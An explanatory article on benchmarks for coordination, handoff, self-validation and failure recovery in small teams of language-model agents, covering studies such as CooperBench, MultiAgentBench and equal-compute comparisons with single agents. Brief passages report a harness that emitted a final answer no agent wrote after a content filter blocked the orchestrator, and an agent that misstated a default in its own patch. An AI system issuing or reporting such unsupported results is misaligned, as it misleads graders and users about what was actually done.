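# Benchmarks for coordination and failure recovery in small teams of AI agents

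## What an agent team is and how agents are tested

An agent team is a group of two to about ten AI agents that divide one task, pass work to one another, check the result and continue working when something fails. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and produces text in reply. The agents may be copies of one model with different instructions, or they may be different models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The best-known benchmarks for agents score one agent working alone.

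A team that works without human supervision needs to coordinate its members, hand off unfinished work, validate its own results, and recover from failures in the middle of a task. Meiklejohn (2026) notes in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 1* that the designers of the first wave of these systems, from 2023, treated failure as the end of the run and provided no recovery paths. He sees a shift towards measuring why teams fail only from about 2025.

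### Agents, harnesses, traces and graders

A language model by itself answers once and stops. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, where the model reads the task and the history so far, chooses an action such as a file edit or a shell command, receives the result, and chooses again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts each such loop run by one model instance as one agent, however many tools it uses. A model that rereads and criticises its own draft is therefore still a single agent. A team needs at least two loops and some channel between them.

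The harness is the software around the models. It supplies tools, carries messages, stores memory, enforces time limits and retries failed calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can greatly affect the score. Meiklejohn cites SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent whose score on a standard benchmark rose 10.7 percentage points when its developers redesigned the interface between the model and the computer without changing the model.

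Every run leaves a trace, the time-ordered record of what the agents did and saw. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write a single agent's trace as an initial observation o₀ followed by one triple per step, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂) and so on. In each triple, r is the recorded reasoning (if there is any), a is the action, and o is the observation that came back. A team's trace also contains the messages between members.

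The grader is a program, model or person outside the team that decides whether the final result is correct. An outcome grader checks the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent claims. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, and the grader checks the database for the reservation.

### Team topologies

A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In a chain, each agent uses the output of the one before it. ChatDev, a simulated software company from 2023, used a chain of two-agent conversations to go from design to finished code. A chain is easy to follow, but *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agent systems, points out that agents in the middle may never see the full intent of the person who set the task.

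In a hierarchy, an agent called the orchestrator splits up the task, gives the parts to worker agents and collects their results. Microsoft's Magentic-One has an orchestrator and four workers: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs commands in a terminal. Runs are easy to debug because all decisions pass through the orchestrator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two drawbacks: the whole system fails if the orchestrator gets confused, and the orchestrator's working memory has to hold the state of the entire task.

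In a flat group, every agent can write to every other, and no single agent manages the workflow. The number of links grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents need nine links in a chain or under an orchestrator, but 45 in a flat group. Real systems often mix these patterns, and the choice of pattern affects how far one agent's mistake spreads.

### One repair, four properties

Suppose a team of three agents has to repair a program that reads dates from customer records and crashes when a date is missing. A planner reads the bug report, finds the faulty function and the two files that call it, and writes a plan. A coder changes the code. A checker writes new tests and decides when the repair is finished. After the coder has changed the function and one of the two files, the tool that runs the tests stops responding.

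Coordination means fitting one's actions and messages to those of other agents so that the joint result works. The coder and the checker, for example, have to agree on what the function should do with an empty date. If the coder makes it return a blank value while the checker writes a test that expects an error message, the repair fails even though each choice is defensible. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the direction of the agents' activities. More communication does not necessarily improve coordination, since the coder and checker could exchange twenty messages without discussing the empty date.

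A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work, and of information about it, from one agent to another. Suppose the coder reaches its time limit and the checker takes over the editing. The checker inherits the changed files, but it may not learn that one calling file is still untouched, or that no test has run since the last edit, unless the coder left a record of this. KC and Budathoki (2026) observe in *Handoff Debt* that even when two agents leave identical files, one successor may continue at once while the other spends many steps rediscovering what its predecessor was trying to do. Agents can coordinate while both are still working and can ask each other questions, but in this handoff the checker has only what the coder left behind when it stopped.

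Self-validation is the team's own check of its work, made without the grader before the team declares the task finished. The checker runs the tests on the complete repair and compares the changes with the bug report. It gives a verdict but doesn't repair anything. Approving the patch without running any tests doesn't count as self-validation, even if the patch is correct.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies terms from the engineering of dependable systems to agents, and these terms are needed to define self-recovery. A fault is a candidate cause, such as the dead test tool. An error is a deviation in the state of the system, such as a record that the code was tested when the coder had only misread the tool's blank output as "no tests failed". A failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver, such as a broken repair delivered to the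 user. Agents self-recover when their own later actions resolve an error without outside help. In this example, the coder would restart the tool, run the tests again and correct the record.

Validation and recovery can occur separately. Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors in traces of single agents using web browsers and desktop programs, with models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5. The agents resolved 725 of these errors, 172 of them without visibly recognizing the problem; they carried on and it went away. A checker can also spot a defect that nobody repairs. Even a successful local recovery may not complete the task, since the coder may get the test tool working again and still forget the second calling file.

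### How an ordinary agent benchmark works

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are two widely used tests of coding agents. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and turned at least one test from failing to passing. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

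The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests of existing behaviour, a median of 51 per task, must still pass. The score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch therefore all count equally as failures.

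In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. It wrote each patch in one go from files that a search program had picked, so it was not yet an agent in the present sense. Anthropic reports scores above 80% for later systems on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset that still has some defective tests.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as building software from source or configuring a server. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment), a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task can be done. The standard agent types into a terminal until it stops, and the tests then check what it left in the container. In a typical result from *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), this agent, using GPT-5.5,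 solved 21 of 36 tasks (58%) in a development subset.

In their usual form, both benchmarks give one agent one uninterrupted run and one final test. An agent working on the date bug in this setup cannot show two of the four properties, because it has nobody to coordinate with or hand work to. Self-validation and recovery can still occur, but they affect the score only through the result. An agent that gets the broken test tool working again, then finds and corrects its own mistake, passes, but so does one that never ran a test and whose first patch was right by luck. Similarly, an agent that approved its own broken patch scores zero, as does one that ran out of time and knew its work was incomplete. Neither benchmark deliberately breaks a tool partway through the run, so an agent needs to recover only when something happens to go wrong.

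A researcher can test a team in place of the single agent, as Kim and colleagues did on both benchmarks. Coordination and handoff then affect the score, but a low score does not show which of them caused it. Kim and colleagues likewise criticize earlier evaluations of teams for reporting final accuracy but not how errors and information moved between members. To measure a property separately, researchers have to read the traces or design an experiment around it. For example, KC and Budathoki froze the half-repaired files and varied only the notes the next agent received.

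### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The usual argument for caring about recovery is that errors compound across steps. Suppose the date repair takes five steps (read the report, plan, edit, test, approve) and each succeeds 95% of the time. If a single failed step ruins the run, the team succeeds in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of its runs. If the agents repair half of the failed steps before anything else depends on them, each step ends well with probability 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975, and the team succeeds in 0.975⁵ ≈ 88% of its runs. The failure rate drops from about 23% to about 12%.

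For longer tasks, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful general formula. The success rate after t steps is pᵗ, where p is the accuracy of one step, so success falls to a chosen rate s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Repairing half of the errors roughly doubles the length of task that the team can manage. For example, raising accuracy from 95% to 97.5% per step moves the point at which the team's chance of success drops below one half from the 14th step to the 28th.

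The calculation assumes that p stays constant and that steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the next. In real teams, steps can fail together or succeed together. If the planner misreads the bug report, the coder implements the misreading and the checker tests for it, so one mistake spoils several steps. In the extreme case where all five steps either succeed or fail together, a team whose steps each have a 95% chance of success succeeds 95% of the time, far above the 77% given by the formula.

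Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task, in which a model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. They rewrote the model's history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in very large models. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering, so it may be weaker in systems that work this way. For real tasks, Wang and colleagues cite an older result in which GPT-4's edits in SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They warn that hard tasks may cause both the first failure and the next, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

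Whether the failure rate stays constant over a run is unsettled. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant rate fitted the data on software tasks well, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He took this as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 he concluded instead that the rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates from a mixture of tasks cannot show whether it does. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with 20%. The average failure rate falls from 10.5% at the first step to 5.9% at the sixth because most of the hard runs have already failed, not because any run has become more reliable. Repeated runs of the same task are needed to tell the two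 explanations apart.

The independent model is still a reasonable baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Wang and colleagues offer a slightly richer model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. With invented but plausible numbers, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. With these numbers, a team can complete many more runs by noticing and removing errors while they are still repairable, even if it makes just as many of them.

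### What "without human repair" excludes

The phrase rules out a person who restarts the test tool, edits the patch, gives a hint or picks the good run out of several. It should also rule out help from the grader, such as letting a team see the results of the hidden tests and try again. It should likewise rule out a separate monitoring program that sends the agent corrective advice, which Duan and colleagues class as intervention rather than self-recovery. People's work before the run starts is allowed, since somebody has to write the instructions, assign the roles and choose the tools.

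It is unclear whether retries built into the harness should count as the agent's own recovery. If the test tool hangs, for example, the harness might wait thirty seconds and resend the command successfully without the coder doing anything. Duan and colleagues count an agent's built-in retry and reflection mechanisms as self-recovery, which is consistent if the agent is the model and harness together. This is probably the right way to count for a buyer of the whole system, but it is misleading when comparing models, because a model can get credit for repairs made entirely by its harness. Magentic-One is an intermediate case because its harness triggers reflection and replanning when an agent has looped more than twice, but the model chooses the next step. A benchmark that reports recovery rates should at least state which retries the harness performs and count them separately.

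A harness can also hide a breakdown. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One in a public collection called Who&When. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If one of those answers had been correct, a grader that checked only the final answer would have recorded a success for the team.

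## What a team's task score shows, and the comparison with a single agent

Developers who present a new agent team often report that it scored higher than a single agent. Concluding from this that the team's members coordinated well requires assuming that the team and the single agent had the same compute, information and tools, and that the task needs more than one agent.

If any of these is false, something other than coordination may explain the score. In the date repair, a team could beat a lone coder because it generated three times as much text, because only its planner had seen the customer's error log, or because only its checker could run the tests. It could also win because three separate attempts have a better chance of producing a correct repair than one.

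### Equal compute

Teams usually use more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, than a single agent does. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes software engineering's classic warning about adding people to a late project and applies it to agents that build web applications. It reports that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but the total, which the user pays for, kept rising as the team grew.

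Extra compute can raise a team's score without any coordination. Suppose one agent solves a task in 40% of its attempts. If five copies work separately, with no information about each other, and their failures are independent, at least one of them is right in 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of cases. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy only if a good test exists.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the budget. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and required the model to link several facts, such as finding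 the birthplace of a certain film's director. A separate language model compared each answer with the reference answer.

The five teams divided the budget in different ways:

- In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in order, and an aggregator wrote the answer.
- In the parallel-subtask team, workers answered separate parts of the question at the same time.
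- In the role team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each received the whole question.
- In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticized each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge chose one answer.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and both collections.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
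|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Most teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning. The single agent led the best team by three percentage points at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 it led the role team by only 0.3 points. These results are better evidence that the teams had no advantage at equal compute than for the title's claim that single agents outperform teams. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%, although Tran and Kiela count the single agent as best or statistically tied at every budget above 100 tokens.

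A team and a single agent with the same token cap may also use different numbers of tokens. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent produced roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens per question, while the sequential team produced 480 to 570. The team used about twice as many thinking tokens but solved fewer questions, 337 against 389 out of 1,175. It solved 72 that the single agent missed, often because it had considered more candidate answers. A second run of the single agent might have solved some of those, so we cannot attribute all 72 to teamwork.

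Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams on tasks that involve tools. They tested nine models: three sizes of GPT-5, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, two of which lacked results for Sonnet 3.7 because it was no longer available. To equalize compute, they allowed the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member.

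The study reports a matched average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for teams and single agents, but its other figures do not fit this. Teams averaged between 11.4 and 44.3 turns, against 7.2 for a single agent. The most elaborate kind of team succeeded almost as often as the single agent (45.2% against 46.6%) but had only a fifth as many successes per token. With equal token use, their successes per token would also have been nearly equal. Perhaps the messages between agents used tokens beyond the matched reasoning tokens. If so, teams had more tokens in total, which may explain part of their gains in this study and rules out a smaller budget as the cause of their losses.

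### Equal information and equal tools

Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

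I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

A summary of a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. An agent with access to C could write the same messages as the team and apply whatever rule the team uses to turn them into an answer, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

The argument assumes that the single agent has everything the team has, so it does not apply if one team member has a document or a password that the single agent lacks. It also assumes the best possible use of C, but real models often overlook facts in their input. A message that states the crucial fact plainly may help a model more than fifty pages that include it.

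To test this last possibility, Tran and Kiela damaged the input to Qwen3-30B-A3B on MuSiQue, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they masked 30% of the input tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 70%, the team was ahead, but this result covers only one model and one set of questions. Deleting tokens produced no clear reversal. When Tran and Kiela lengthened the input with irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent's lead was smaller but lasted throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't support the description of long contexts as a weak spot of single agents in The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

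None of these agents had tools, so the study doesn't show whether a team can search or run programs more effectively than one agent. Within each benchmark, Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, from two in Terminal-Bench to 16 in WorkBench, a set of office tasks. They expected many tools to hurt teams because each member has a smaller share of the budget for using them. Their regression suggests this, but they treat the effect as a tendency because they had data from only six benchmarks. On WorkBench, which had the most tools, a flat team scored slightly higher than the single agent.

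### Tasks that need more than one agent

The four kinds of team in Kim and colleagues' study differ in who can write to whom. Members of an independent team never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator, a decentralized team is a flat group whose members debate, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers send each other some direct messages. The table shows average success across models and the change from the single agent's score.

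| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +1.7% | −19.2% |
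| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. The traces help explain the extremes. A financial question splits into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were already available to every agent, so only the third agent did necessary work.

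The coordination gap is one agent's success rate on a whole workload minus a team's success rate on the same workload. On PlanCraft it was 22 to 40 percentage points. Even perfect communication would not have made it useful to divide the work, so a gap like this does not necessarily mean that the agents communicated badly.

A gain is just as ambiguous. On Finance-Agent, even the weakest team, the independent one, improved on the single agent by 57%. Its agents never exchanged a message, yet they achieved about 70% of the largest gain in the study. On BrowseComp-Plus, the independent team did 35% worse than the single agent, while the decentralized team did 9.2% better. The difference between these two teams is better evidence that communication helped than either team's comparison with the single agent. It is still imperfect, because the decentralized teams in the study took more than twice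 as many turns as the independent ones.

Kim and colleagues also argue that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, because there is too little left to improve. This threshold fits the results on SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft but not WorkBench, where single agents scored 62.9% and a decentralized team scored slightly higher. They report that it held for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with one of the two coding benchmarks, each tested on only 20 tasks.

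The 45% figure is much less certain than it looks. It comes from dividing the estimated effect of the number of agents by the estimated extent to which a strong single agent reduces that effect. The first estimate is 0.040, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the effect could be zero. The second is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all 260 configurations coming from six benchmarks. The main term that remains significant is the single-agent score by itself, which shows only that success is generally higher on tasks that single agents do well on. It is a reasonable hypothesis that teams help most where single agents are weak, but these estimates don't support using 45% as a cut-off.

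Kim and colleagues' measurements of coordination explain little of the variation in scores. A regression that uses only model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0% of the variation in scores across held-out configurations. Adding the single-agent score, the coordination measurements (such as message density, repeated work and overhead) and the interactions between these factors raises this to 37.3%. One reason may be that they used a single average of each measurement for each kind of team, so two decentralized teams received the same values even if one coordinated well and the other badly.

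Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused in the traces, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

### Scoring coordination directly

Since the task score is ambiguous, a benchmark could score coordination separately, as *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) does for six scenarios. In four, the agents share a goal, which is to write a research proposal, build a structure in Minecraft, diagnose a faulty database or develop software. In the other two, they bargain over resources or play Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles. Fixed rules determine most task scores, but a language model grades the research proposals and the bargaining.

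A language model also produces the coordination score. It reads the task, the agents' profiles and their messages, and rates their communication on a five-point scale. It similarly rates their planning, which covers how well they organized the work, kept to their roles and adapted. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

The five models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and three Llama models, all now several generations old. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the best coordination score, 75.0, and the worst task score, 0.21 out of 100. In the software scenario, ranking the five models by coordination gives the exact reverse of ranking them by task score. GPT-3.5 Turbo coordinated best and wrote the worst software, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The same model led on both scores in only two of the six scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf,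 yet Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score.

The agents may have coordinated well but lacked the skill to build or program, which is how Zhu and colleagues interpret the Minecraft result. Or the judge may have rewarded messages that sounded cooperative, whether or not the agents acted on them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with human ratings, but a human who reads only the messages could be misled in the same way.

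The benchmark has a third measure, based on milestones, and this one penalizes division of labour. A language model records which agents contributed to each milestone. With N agents and M milestones, if agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, the measure is

(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M).

A single agent that reaches all ten milestones of a task scores 10/10, or 100%. Five agents that reach two each, without duplicating any work, also complete the task but score 10/50, or 20%. The team would score 100% only if every agent contributed to every milestone.

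Zhu and colleagues varied the team from one to seven agents on 20 research tasks. The milestone measure fell as the team grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of collaboration, but some of the fall may come from dividing by the number of agents. The coordination score rose sharply between one agent and three, but a single agent automatically gets zero for communication because it has nobody to write to. The task score rose gradually, but the larger teams also had more information and more compute, since each agent came with its own research profile and its own allowance of text.

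### An audit of existing benchmarks

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, proposes four kinds of measurement that a benchmark for teams should report. The labels E1 to E4 are his:

- E1 is task success.
- E2 is parallel efficiency, such as the time one agent needs divided by the time the team needs, or the share of the agents' actions that are relevant to the task.
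- E3 is the quality of collaboration, for example how many messages merely repeat earlier ones and whether a debate reaches a resolution.
- E4 is the overhead and risk of working as a team. It includes the tokens spent on delegation and messages, the spread of one bad message through the team, and vulnerability to malicious instructions.

Zhang calls a benchmark "MAS-native", or native to multi-agent systems, if it reports at least three of the four measures, E1 to E4. No benchmark in his audit fully meets this standard. SWE-bench and the web benchmarks WebArena and BrowseComp report only E1. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, also reports running time. MultiAgentBench comes closest among the open benchmarks. It reports task success and, depending on the scenario, parts of E2 and E3. TAMAS covers only the safety part of E4. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has an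 internal benchmark for large groups of agents, but outsiders cannot inspect it.

The audit is one researcher's reading of 84 selected works up to May 4, 2026, 18 of them benchmarks. Its main argument holds regardless of the count. If a benchmark reports only task success, a team that coordinates better looks the same as one that makes more attempts.

The rule of three is too lenient for this purpose, because a benchmark could satisfy it by measuring task success, speed and token cost without measuring collaboration. Five agents that never communicate could do well on all three. The four categories also don't require any test of what happens when one agent takes over another's unfinished work or when a tool fails partway through.

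### Information that only the group carries

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for coordination in the agents' behaviour, without a judge or a single-agent baseline. His central concept is synergy, which is information that several agents carry together but none carries alone. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and win if their choices differ. One agent's choice reveals nothing about whether they win, but the two choices together determine the result. If the agents always made the same choice, the second agent's choice would add nothing to the first's, and the information would be redundant.

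Riedl measured synergy in a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the proposals must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not see each other's guesses and do not know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 53 and there are ten agents. The total is 50 if they all guess 5 and 60 if they all guess 6, and identical agents can alternate between these totals forever. To succeed, the agents need to behave differently from one another while pursuing the same target. For example, they reach 53 if seven guess 5 and three guess 6.

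One of his tests asks whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do. With V_t for the group's error in round t, and X_k,t for agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target, the score is

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1).

A positive value is evidence of synergy, but a negative value does not rule it out, because information shared by several agents is subtracted once for each of them. Riedl therefore adds a test on pairs of agents and a test of whether three agents predict the group's next error better than the best pair among them.

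Apparent synergy can also arise by chance or because all the agents react to the same feedback. To check for this, Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, which removes stable roles. The other shifts the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents.

In preliminary runs with 7,150 groups of three to 15 GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiment randomly assigned each group of ten agents one of three sets of instructions. Groups given only the rules of the game showed synergy over time but little alignment towards the target. Agents that also received a persona, with an occupation and a personality, developed stable differences. These differences complemented each other and served the shared goal only when the instructions also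 told the agents to think about what the others might do. According to The Decoder's *A new information-theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work*, only about one in ten groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved the task.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) highlights Riedl's finding that the interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), although neither did alone. Groups did better when their members responded to the same goal and also contributed different things. A benchmark that rewarded synergy alone would therefore credit groups whose members complement each other in ways that do not help with the task.

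Riedl does not claim that a group beats a single agent at this game. One agent in control of the total could halve the remaining range after each answer. His experiment is evidence that agents can coordinate even where using a team has no obvious benefit. Finance-Agent shows the opposite case, in which a team can beat a single agent with little coordination.

The method would be hard to apply to a team that repairs software. It requires a number for each agent in every round, a measure of the whole group's progress, and enough rounds to estimate the probabilities. Even in the guessing game, Riedl had to reduce each guess to "high" or "low" to get usable estimates from short runs. A coder's edit is harder to express as a number than a guess is, and a repair may involve only a few exchanges between the coder and the checker.

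## Coordination between agents working at the same time

Agents working at the same time have to plan around their partners' unfinished changes. In the date repair, the coder and the checker could agree in one message on what the function should do with an empty date, but one of them has to raise the question before both have written their code. If neither does, each may write code that is sound on its own but fails when combined with the other's.

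### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination on 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. For these libraries, the researchers wrote groups of features that programmers could plausibly add to the same version of the code. Each feature is a small addition or fix, with 52 changed lines on average. Every pair of features from the same group makes a task, which gives 652 tasks. For each group, the researchers also wrote a single solution that contains all the features and passes all the tests, so every task can be solved. In 77.3% of the tasks, however, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents usually need to coordinate.

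A run has four stages:

1. Each of the two agents receives the description of its own feature and its own copy of the code. It cannot see its partner's description or files.
2. Both agents work at once, with up to 100 actions each. They can send each other messages in ordinary language at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's next prompt.
3. A program merges the two patches. It first tries the ordinary merge of git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes, which reports a conflict when both patches change the same block of lines. If the result fails, the program keeps both sides' lines, and if that fails too, a small language model tidies up the conflict.
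4. The grader runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if all of them pass.

If the merged code fails the tests, the program tries the next merging method, so a pair has up to three chances to pass. For comparison, a single agent implements both features alone. The table shows success rates calculated from the published counts of solved tasks, and the coordination gap between one agent and two.

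| Model | One agent | Two agents | Coordination gap | Pair's rate as a share of one agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 points | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 points | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 points | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 points | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 points | 73% |

Khatua and colleagues summarize the first two rows as about 25% success for pairs, around half the rate for single agents. A smaller budget cannot explain the lower rate, since each agent in a pair can take 100 actions of its own.

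The drop in percentage points from solo to paired work makes weak models look good, because a model that solves 6.3% of tasks alone can lose at most 6.3 points. Khatua and colleagues therefore also calculate retention, the share of its single-agent performance that a model keeps when working in a pair, with ten bands of task difficulty weighted equally. GPT-5 retains 0.64 and MiniMax-M2 only 0.46, although MiniMax-M2 is a much better coder than either Qwen model. Strong solo coding evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will code well in a pair.

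They also report that the gap is widest on tasks of medium difficulty, and suggest that agents can spare more effort for coordination when the coding is easy. However, they measure a task's difficulty by how many of the same five models failed it alone. The gap cannot be positive on a task that every model failed alone, so the narrow gap on the hardest tasks follows from how they define difficulty.

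Two agents can also do worse than one without any coordination failure. Suppose each feature has a 60% chance of success, and a single agent building both gets either both right or both wrong, depending on whether it understands the code. The single agent then succeeds 60% of the time. If two agents build one feature each and their mistakes are independent, they both succeed only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, even if their patches never interfere. Two copies of one model probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller, but it may still account for some of the coordination gap.

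### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment with the message tool switched off. The table shows the share of tasks pairs solved when the program could use only the ordinary git merge and when it could use all three methods.

| Model | Git merge, no messages | Git merge, messages | All methods, no messages | All methods, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
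| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Average of five models | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

Messages helped GPT-5 and Claude avoid editing the same lines. They made no clear difference to final success, because the merging program automatically repaired many of the same conflicts by keeping both sides' lines. The finding that communication doesn't help therefore depends on that program. A GPT-5 team that relied on git alone would have gained 6.5 percentage points from exchanging messages.

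The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% when it did not. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers and files more often. These are correlations, so some of the difference may come from pairs that were already doing well for other reasons.

Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreeing on where each agent will edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). Their main example comes from Jinja, a Python library for generating web pages. Jinja has a function that groups a list of records, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values, and the other had to add one that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few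 lines at the top of the function.

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed on the line range and on whose option would come first. The first agent correctly stated that the upper- and lower-case option should be off by default, to match an existing function. The second agent also included that option in its own patch to avoid a conflict, but reported that it was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

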